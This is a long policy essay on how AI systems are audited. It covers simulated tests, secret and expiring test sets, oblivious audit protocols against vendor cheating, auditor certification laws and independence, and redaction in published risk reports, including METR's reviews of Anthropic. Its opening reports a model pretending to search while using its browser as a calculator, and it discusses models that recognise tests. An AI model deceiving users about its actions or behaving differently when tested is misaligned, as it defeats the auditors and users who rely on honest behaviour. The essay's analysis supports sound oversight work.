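The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes in behaviour fairly well. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half after a new release, it was right about the direction 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But overall, its estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were no better than the previous model's rates. It also underestimated, by a factor of about 21, how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

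Agents that use software are harder to test realistically, because the test must imitate every file and service they touch. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses from these files and services. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code and records of earlier responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

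Outside evaluators generally can't get such material, because companies keep users' conversations private, as OpenAI points out. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Better results would require a law that gave auditors access to recent traffic, or made the company run the simulation while the auditor watched. Ordinary traffic contains few emergencies or attempted crimes, so auditors would still need artificial cases for rare dangers.

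### Secret cases that expire

Keeping test cases secret, as NIST does with its photographs, protects them from leaks only for a time, because an auditor who submits them through a vendor's interface reveals them to the vendor. The safest practice is to retire each set after one use and write another of similar difficulty.

New cases can also reveal that earlier ones leaked. If a medical model answers 92% of last year's questions correctly but only 71% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably seen the old questions. The auditor should keep a small part of each set unused, so that the two years' results remain comparable. These measures require money and discipline but no special legal power, unless a law requires the auditor to publish the cases.

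### Proving which version answered

A developer can identify a model by calculating a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model's file. The developer would give the digest to the regulator before the audit, and the auditor could later check that the company was still using the same file. The digest should also cover the instructions, filters and settings, since changing any of these can affect the model's answers.

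A matching digest proves that the company has the file, but it doesn't prove that the file produced a particular answer. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can establish facts about a model without revealing it. Another option is to run the model on secure hardware that keeps a record of what it runs. Godinot and colleagues note that the proofs need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing, while secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. Neither method proves that customers get the same model as the auditor.

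Deployment logs can help an auditor check whether the copy supplied for the audit behaves like the system in use. Suppose the auditor picks 2,000 applications from a supermarket's log and runs them through the copy. The copy's decisions match the logged ones for 85% of the applications, but match each other for 97% when the auditor submits the same applications twice. Random variation can't explain the difference, so the supermarket was probably using another version or other settings. Because a dishonest company could edit the log, the auditor should also compare some entries with the letters that applicants received.

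A company could voluntarily register its system's versions, keep complete logs and give them to the auditor. If it is unwilling, the auditor needs a law that requires it to do so.

### Hiding the test among other cases

In August 2026 Godinot and colleagues published a protocol for an oblivious audit, in which the company answers many cases without learning which ones the auditor will count. With the supermarket's screener it would work as follows:

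1. The auditor and the vendor agree on 10,000 résumés, half from men and half from women.
2. The vendor runs them all, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest of the table. It can't change an answer afterwards without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks 1,000 résumés at random and sends encrypted requests for their answers. For each request, the vendor's computer performs a calculation on the entire table and returns an encrypted reply that only the auditor can read.
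4. The auditor calculates the gap between men and women from those 1,000 answers.

The vendor never learns which answers the auditor read, and the auditor learns nothing about the other 9,000, which limits how much of the vendor's model the audit exposes. The auditor can also include check cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from an unannounced test, to catch the vendor if it has altered any of those answers.

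In an ordinary audit, the vendor could guarantee a pass by changing 35 answers. Here it would have to change 350 just to bring the gap across all 10,000 down to the permitted 5 points, and it would still fail about half the time because a random sample could show a larger gap. Removing the entire gap would take 600 changes and let the vendor pass about 90% of the time. If the auditor included 20 check cases, each with an 80% chance of looking ordinary to the vendor, it would catch the vendor about 43% of the time after 350 changes and 63% after 600.

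Godinot and colleagues made similar calculations with real datasets, assuming that a company was trying to hide half of its true gap from an auditor with 50 check cases.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
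| COMPAS reoffending scores, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS reoffending scores, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on the company being cautious. In all four rows, the calculation for the oblivious audit assumes that the company erases the whole gap to be safer. A company that accepted an even chance of failing could hide only half the gap. It would then alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check cases would be no more likely to expose it. The protocol's most certain benefit is that a company can no longer guarantee a pass by correcting only the cases that count.

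The cryptography adds little overhead. For a table big enough to hold about a million yes-or-no answers, one request took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. The larger burden is answering ten times as many cases, which is trivial for a résumé screener but could be prohibitive for an agent that works for hours on each task.

The protocol works only if the regulator can impose it, the agreed cases resemble real ones, and no group is too small. In the hate speech data, the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases, which is why detection was so unlikely. The vendor knows all 10,000 résumés, so it can still doctor its answers across the whole set or fill the table using a different model from the one it sells. The protocol also can't stop a model from recognising a test, because the model has to read every case.

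### Making deception expensive

Detection deters a company only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose cheating on an audit is worth $10 million to a vendor. If the auditor has a 20% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is 36%, as in the credit card example, a fine of about $28 million would be enough. Better tests can therefore partly replace higher fines, but the $1 million that Illinois allows for a first violation would be too low in either case.

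Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and also had to offer to buy back nearly half a million cars. Only legislators can create penalties on that scale. They should make it an offence to give an auditor false answers or a system different from the one in use. This offence should be separate from any fault in the product, so that a regulator need not prove the deception hurt anyone.

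Fines are a poor remedy for a model that recognises tests by itself. A developer that risked a penalty whenever its model mentioned being tested might train the model to stop mentioning it, leaving auditors knowing less. A better rule would require developers to measure and disclose how often their models recognise tests, and let auditors report a clean result as inconclusive when that rate is high.

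## Who may audit, who certifies them and who pays

An auditor needs the skill to recognise an inconclusive result and the independence to report it to the company paying for the audit. New York City's hiring rule requires auditors to be independent but not skilled. A person with no ties to the vendor or the employer could legally audit the supermarket's résumé screener without knowing what a confidence interval is.

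Newer laws and bills use four methods to find competent auditors. Illinois's statute requires auditors to be competent and leaves developers to apply that requirement. California will keep a public register of AI auditors under a law finalised in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under a companion law, a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The EU uses accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises an auditor as competent and independent. A New York bill introduced in May would require accreditation for the auditors of frontier developers (New York State Senate, *S. 10373*, 2026).

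| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | How an auditor loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | The developer that hires the auditor | Nothing that anyone must file in advance | It has no official status to lose |
| California AB 1405, register by January 2029 | Auditors register themselves, and no official assesses their competence | Business details, certifications, audit procedures and the standards they apply | The agency can remove it for breaking the law, after written notice and a chance to put things right or object |
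| California SB 813, criteria by January 2028 | The Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, proposed benchmarks and methods, and proof of meeting the agency's criteria | The agency can suspend or end the designation, for example for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | A national authority, though the Commission and other member states can object | Usually an accreditation certificate, otherwise documents showing that the body meets the Act's requirements | The authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation |
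| ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard | A national accreditation body | The competence of the certifier's staff and the quality of its procedures | The accreditation body suspends or withdraws the accreditation |
| New York S. 10373, a bill only | A state office, with accreditation compulsory from 2029 | Staff expertise in compliance and frontier model safety, and the ability to handle conflicts of interest | The office revokes it, under rules due by July 2028 |

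### Competence clauses and registers

The Illinois act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer judges whether a firm meets that test. If the developer hired a plainly unqualified firm, the state attorney general could argue that the developer had never obtained the required audit and sue for a penalty. But that would happen only after a bad audit, and the developer would pay the penalty, while a careless auditor could go on to work for another developer.

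The Illinois act's wording lets an accountancy firm qualify by contracting with outside safety experts. The act also bars the developer and the audit firm from having a financial interest in each other. For individual members of the audit team, it only requires the report to describe any conflicts of interest. If a team member owned shares in the developer, the firm would have to disclose it, but the act does not clearly require that person to leave the team.

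Registration in California is more like a directory listing than a licence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, which must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration numbers in all their advertising, and some customers will probably mistake the number for a seal of approval.

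A covered audit is one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. This definition may leave out someone who only submits matched pairs of résumés to a résumé screener, because this tests the screener's answers and not the company's controls.

AB 1405 says little about who is good enough to register, but it imposes several duties on those who do:

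- The team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the particular audit.
- The auditor may not evaluate anything that it designed, developed or operated for the company.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The report must give the scope and results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.
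- The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least ten years.
- The auditor may not retaliate against employees who report its misconduct to the state.

The duty to describe gaps in the evidence is valuable because companies control much of what auditors see. If a vendor refused to hand over its logs, the auditor would have to say so in the report.

Earlier versions of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later.

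Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement makes sense for checking whether a company follows its written procedures, which accountants already do in other fields. But an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone can tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. The profession's code requires competence, so a firm without that expertise would have to hire people who have it or turn down the work.

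### Designation and accreditation

Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on staff, and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. The applicant must also disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. A firm that planned to judge a medical chatbot on 50 multiple-choice questions would have to disclose that in its application, and the agency could reject the application.

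Hiring a designated organisation is voluntary, and the enacted law offers much weaker protection than the legal defence in the 2025 bill. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not settle it.

An earlier draft would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission. The agency must instead consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but some of the companies under assessment will help write the criteria for their assessors.

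Other states are considering similar organisations. The trade association TechNet told the committee about a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study.

The EU's notified bodies face the most developed rules. Each must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, carry liability insurance and have enough expert staff of its own. If an authority withdraws a body's designation, the authority must review the certificates the body has issued and require the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. AB 1405 has no equivalent, so if California removed an auditor from its register for dishonesty, the auditor's old reports would remain in circulation.

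ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its use of AI. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess the certifiers. The resulting certificate is evidence only about a vendor's procedures, such as those for testing and monitoring.

The New York bill would let a large frontier developer hire any verifier until 2029, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, the developer could hire only accredited verifiers. The state office could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a time after they leave, which would close the gap in California's law. The office would have to review its rules every year to account for changes in the market and the science.

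### When companies choose their own auditors

Suppose two registered firms each offer to audit the supermarket's screener for $20,000. One tests several pass marks and looks closely at small groups of applicants. The other does the legal minimum. The vendor hires the second firm because it knows the thorough one is more likely to find something embarrassing. If most vendors do the same, the thorough firm must lower its standards or lose business, even though nobody has offered a bribe or told a lie.

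*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evidence from other industries and repeatedly found leniency where the people being inspected choose the inspector. Car owners who have a choice tend to pick a lenient inspector, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Researchers have found similar problems in credit ratings, accounting and factory inspections. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits also found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

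Selling other services makes the conflict of interest worse. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. Consultants who advised on chief executives' pay recommended higher salaries when they also sold the company other services. An AI auditor could face the same temptation if it hoped to win a contract to fix the screener.

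Two early audits of hiring software show how a client can influence an audit without altering its findings. Pymetrics, which sold games-based tests for job applicants, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue, which sold automated video interviews, controlled the scope of its audit. The auditor reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. A client with this kind of influence can choose questions that will produce flattering answers, even if the auditor answers them accurately.

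Auditors of frontier developers also depend heavily on each client, because there are so few developers. An auditor with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left, so it has more reason to avoid displeasing a client than a firm that audits hundreds of employers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with these audits. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one.

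The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold payment.
3. Independent agencies measured the pollution again at a random selection of plants and compared the results with the auditors' reports.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

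Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This modest reduction came from changing the auditors' incentives, without tightening the pollution limits.

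The experiment is strong evidence for the reforms as a package, but weaker evidence for any one of them. Raji and colleagues cite it as showing that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them. But plants in the new system also could no longer choose their auditors, and the auditors knew that someone might check their work. A law that copied only the common pool might achieve much less.

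Parts of the package would be easy to apply to hiring software. A regulator could take a fee from every vendor, assign auditors at random from a register, and have a second auditor resubmit some of the matched pairs. If the first auditor reported an impact ratio of 0.95 and the second got 0.75 from the same résumés and the same version of the screener, the regulator would know which report to investigate.

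Re-checks need not cost much. If an audit costs $20,000, a re-check costs half as much, and the regulator re-checks one audit in ten, re-checks add an average of $1,000, or 5%, to the cost of each audit. An auditor who falsified ten reports would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked.

Frontier audits are harder to organise this way. A second team can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but an Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, and two competent teams might reasonably disagree. Re-checking would also expose the developer's secrets to more people. Random assignment needs several capable auditors, and there may not be enough for the largest developers.

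### What the laws say about pay

Unlike the Gujarat model, the American state laws all let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Their main safeguard is a ban on payment that depends on the auditor's findings. In Illinois, a developer may not condition "any payment or the amount of any payment" on what the auditor finds. SB 813 has nearly the same rule for designated organisations, which may charge reasonable market rates. The New York bill has a similar ban.

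AB 1405 is less explicit. It allows "reasonable compensation" and does not mention payment by results. But it bars auditors from having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and a bonus for a favourable report would almost certainly count as one.

Rules that bar developers from tying an auditor's fee to its findings still allow them to hire a different auditor the next year if they dislike the report. Auditors can foresee this, so they still have an incentive to please the developer.

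Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Auditors also may not sell the platform related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The 12-month rule reduces the incentive to be lenient in the hope of winning a consulting contract. Ten years is a long time, however, and a platform can still drop an auditor it dislikes much sooner.

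A legislature could weaken the threat of dismissal by requiring companies to appoint an auditor for a fixed term, say three years, and to get a regulator's permission before ending the contract early. It could also take the choice of auditor away from the company, as California's proposed ASSURE Act would do for evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Even with pooled funding, evaluators would still partly depend on a developer if it chose who received the money.

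### A board to audit the auditors

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the accounting board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

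The AI board could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors and decide what an audit should cover and which standards it should meet. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, ban all auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and require companies to change auditors periodically. It might also vet auditors before they got access to confidential systems. Raji and colleagues would like a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the audit.

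The evidence from accounting is encouraging. One study in their review found that the board's inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker firms out of the market. Another found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies.

The evidence for compulsory auditor rotation is mixed. A new auditor may notice problems the last one had grown used to, but will need time to learn how the company works. At a frontier developer with its own internal tools and thousands of experiments, this learning could take up much of the first audit.

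Stricter entry requirements do not reliably produce better professionals. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for American accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and another found that tougher licensing of dentists did not improve patients' teeth. The evidence for training is better. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

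Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to state licences, which tend to reduce the supply of a service just when demand for it is growing. They would open accreditation to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics and commercial auditors. In their survey of existing audit systems, every scheme that let the audited company select and pay its auditor also required accreditation. The Illinois act is unusual by comparison, because it lets the developer both choose the auditor and judge whether the auditor is competent.

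California's new agency powers are much weaker than those of such a board, which could inspect a random sample of audits every year without waiting for a whistleblower. Under AB 1405 the agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but it has no duty to inspect audits routinely. A company has no reason to complain about an undeservedly good audit, and outsiders may never see the results. Most useful complaints would have to come from the audit firm's employees, which is why the law's protection for them matters.

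The June draft of the Great American AI Act would come closer to the proposal. A federal centre would license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, review audit results and revoke licences.

A board that oversees auditors can itself be compromised. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to American regulators, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential information about which of the firm's audits the oversight board would inspect, and had altered past audit work. Some of the information came through people KPMG had hired from the board. A board overseeing AI auditors would need to keep its inspection list as secret as auditors keep their test cases, and to limit when its employees can take jobs at the firms they inspect.

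### Whether it is too early to certify anyone

A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature and fundamentally flawed", according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). It argued that audits without agreed standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight would be costly and inconsistent, and could damage trust in auditing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also opposed the bill, saying that the field lacked standards for conducting audits, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

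The California Board of Accountancy also had doubts: it expected inconsistencies in who performed the audits and how, and warned of overlap between regulators. The final law's separate route for accountants partly addresses the overlap.

Nobody seems to know how many qualified AI auditors exist. A count would require an agreed qualification, and California's register may not open until 2029. The Chamber and three other trade associations called the auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the Illinois act relies on "a profession that does not exist".

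Firms already audit hiring software in New York, but auditors for frontier models are scarcer. OpenAI named only four organisations as embedded assessors, and one of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer, so strict rules on past employment would further reduce the supply of auditors.

Supporters reply that the field is immature partly because it has no rules. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that auditing is a new field and needs structure and standards to grow. Another group, Oakland Privacy, expected people to move into the work once there was a market for it, and thought a register would help inexperienced companies find auditors. The Assembly committee concluded from the trade associations' own letter that the main obstacle to independent audits was the lack of a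 framework for deciding who may conduct them and for ensuring that auditors are competent and independent. The two California bills were meant to supply that framework.

The Chamber's argument is also partly an objection to mandatory audits, which AB 1405 does not itself require. The law regulates people who perform audits, and as of July 2026 the Assembly committee knew of no California law that required a company to undergo one. The objection applies more directly to Illinois, where developers must hire auditors from 2028 whether or not the profession is ready.

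The objection is strongest against certifying expertise. If researchers disagree about how to test whether a model could escape its developer's control, an agency that declares an auditor competent to run that test claims knowledge it does not have. A developer could then use the certificate to reassure the public. The objection has little force against rules on independence and record-keeping, because an agency can forbid an auditor from owning shares in its client, or require it to keep its evidence for ten years, without a mature science of AI testing.

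In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government help create certifications for auditors. It also said that, until auditors can rely on agreed standards, they should disclose how they chose their methods so that others can evaluate their work. AB 1405 partly does this by requiring auditors to file their procedures and the basis for any claims about accuracy, although they may redact trade secrets.

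Registration fees could keep small auditors out. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through these fees. If only 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford that, but a small non-profit with the relevant technical skills might not. The legislature could avoid this by funding the register from general taxation, or by charging each firm according to how much audit work it does.

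## What the public is told

The supermarket's auditor gives its report to the chain, and the law determines how much of it a rejected applicant can read. In New York City, the applicant would find a few rows of figures on the chain's jobs page. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user of a very large video platform can read the audit report itself, except for the parts the platform has removed.

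### Who publishes, and when

| Law | Who publishes | What they publish | Deadline | What may stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer | Audit date, data source, numbers of applicants, selection rates and impact ratios | Before using the tool, and until six months after last using it | The auditor's full report |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The audit report and the platform's response to it | Three months after receiving the report | Confidential information, and details that could weaken security or harm users |
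| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | The developer | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report | 30 days after receiving the report | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York S. 10373, a bill only | The auditor, with a link on the developer's website | The auditor's own summary | 60 days after the auditor completes the report, then 15 days for the link | The full report, and the same kinds of detail as in Illinois |

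Audit results can be months old before the public sees them. If a platform receives a report every year and waits the full three months to publish it, the newest public report can be 15 months old when the next one appears. That may not matter much for a platform's complaints procedure, but a frontier developer can replace its main model several times in 15 months.

Of the four laws, only the European one requires the company to respond to the auditor publicly. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to write a second report that must explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

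In Illinois, the developer does all the publishing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text, requires the developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the clause still entitles them only to a version "with redactions". The attorney general may therefore have to rely on a report that a company has redacted when deciding whether to sue that company.

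The New York bill would let the attorney general inspect the full report on request. But the New York State Senate's text also exempts that report from public-records requests, so the public would get only a summary written by the auditor. In Illinois, the public would get the report itself, with some passages missing, and a summary written by the company.

Most people will read only the summary of an audit, so it matters who writes it. A company can describe a narrow audit as a broad one. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, had reviewed only one of those assessments. People who wanted to check the announcement had to accept confidentiality terms before they could download the report.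 Alex Engler, a policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, read it and concluded that it did not support such a general claim.

The New York bill has two safeguards against a developer misrepresenting its audit. The auditor publishes the summary, and the auditor's report must identify any public statements by the developer about catastrophic risk that are inconsistent with the findings. Illinois relies on its ban on materially false or misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that quoted only the one favourable sentence from a mixed report might well escape a penalty.

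An auditor's own summary can still be too favorable, since the developer is paying for the audit and may want to see a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Readers can judge whether a company kept to that limit only if they can see what changed. When Anthropic planned to revise a risk report that the evaluator METR had already reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the differences.

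The two American schemes would work better combined. The auditor would write the summary, the developer would publish the redacted report alongside it, and the attorney general would get an unredacted copy.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a result

A statement that a screener "passed an independent audit" tells an applicant almost nothing. To judge the result, a reader needs six pieces of information:

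- which version of the system the auditor tested, with what settings, and when
- where the cases came from and how many there were
- what the auditor measured, with the uncertainty, so that the supermarket's screener would have a gap of 12 percentage points and a range of 9 to 15
- what access the auditor had, including anything it asked for and did not get
- who paid for the audit, who chose its scope, and what other ties the auditor has to the company
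- what the auditor did not test

HireVue's audit does badly on this list. An employer using one of the company's other products could learn nothing about it from the audit. The auditor did not test the models itself, so it had no test cases to count and no gap to measure. The most important fact for a job applicant would have been the last one on the list, that nobody had tested the other assessments, but the press release left it out.

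New York City's compulsory summary is better on some points and worse on others. It must give the source of the data and the number of people in each group, so a statistician could work out the uncertainty, although the employer doesn't have to state it. It gives the date when the employer began using the tool, but not the tool's version. It doesn't have to describe the auditor's access or interests, or even name the auditor.

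Reports under the Digital Services Act must include the auditor's name, a declaration of interests, the methods, and an explanation of anything the auditor was unable to check. Illinois requires a list of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods, and the nature of the information they reviewed. It does not explicitly require a list of what the auditor left out, though a careful reader could infer some of this from the methods.

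Disclosing conflicts of interest lets other people debate them, though it doesn't remove them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and answers the title's question with "No", arguing that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Readers may disagree, since METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

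### When the evidence is redacted

Anthropic's published risk reports on its own models have missing passages, and one of METR's reviews shows how much those passages can matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. It included a long appendix on how the company monitors the use of its models internally. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report.

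Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. Readers of the review learn about this weakness, but they still can't examine the examples and judge how serious they are.

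Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that, during its checks before publication, they made only minor changes in response to its feedback and did not change any conclusions. Without that statement, readers would not know whether the company had removed material, because cuts can leave no visible gap.

METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research involved heavier redaction. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's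 public wording was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Because so much of the evidence is redacted, an outsider can't tell whether that range is too wide or too narrow. The published benchmark evidence gives a main estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

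METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

That reason is legitimate, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic said it redacts text that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", which means the company weighs its own commercial interests against the public's. As a check, Anthropic asks its internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. The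 New York bill would make a similar check compulsory by requiring the auditor to report whether the developer's redactions to its published safety documents complied with the law. In Illinois, the next year's auditor could perhaps do the same, since the redaction rules are in the section of the act that the audit covers.

Outside assessors who work inside the companies also face limits on what they can publish. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions from METR's embedded team, but Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

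Delaying a finding can do as much harm as redacting it. If an assessor finds that a new model gives useful help with cyberattacks, but the finding appears six weeks after the model's release, customers go those six weeks without the warning. Some delay is reasonable, though, when the finding describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company repairs it. People who find security flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A law could similarly set a maximum delay and require the report to state how long the company held it up.

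At a minimum, every published audit should state whether its conclusions depend on anything the reader can't see. METR now does this routinely. Its report on four developers in early 2026 begins with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets. But the contract or the law has to guarantee the auditor's right to include it, because a company that can redact anything could redact the statement too.

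Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public should see the evidence behind a verdict, even when the verdict is trustworthy. According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models only to do well on the existing tests. Others can't improve those methods or turn them into standards if all they see is an expert's judgement. A company's financial audit report can be a page long because accountants broadly agree on what the auditor did to reach the verdict. Auditors of frontier AI have no such agreement yet, so their readers need to see more of the reasoning.

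### What happened after Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit can change AI systems concerns face-analysis software from 2017 and 2018, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin tone. All three programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies and then published them with the companies' names.

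Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
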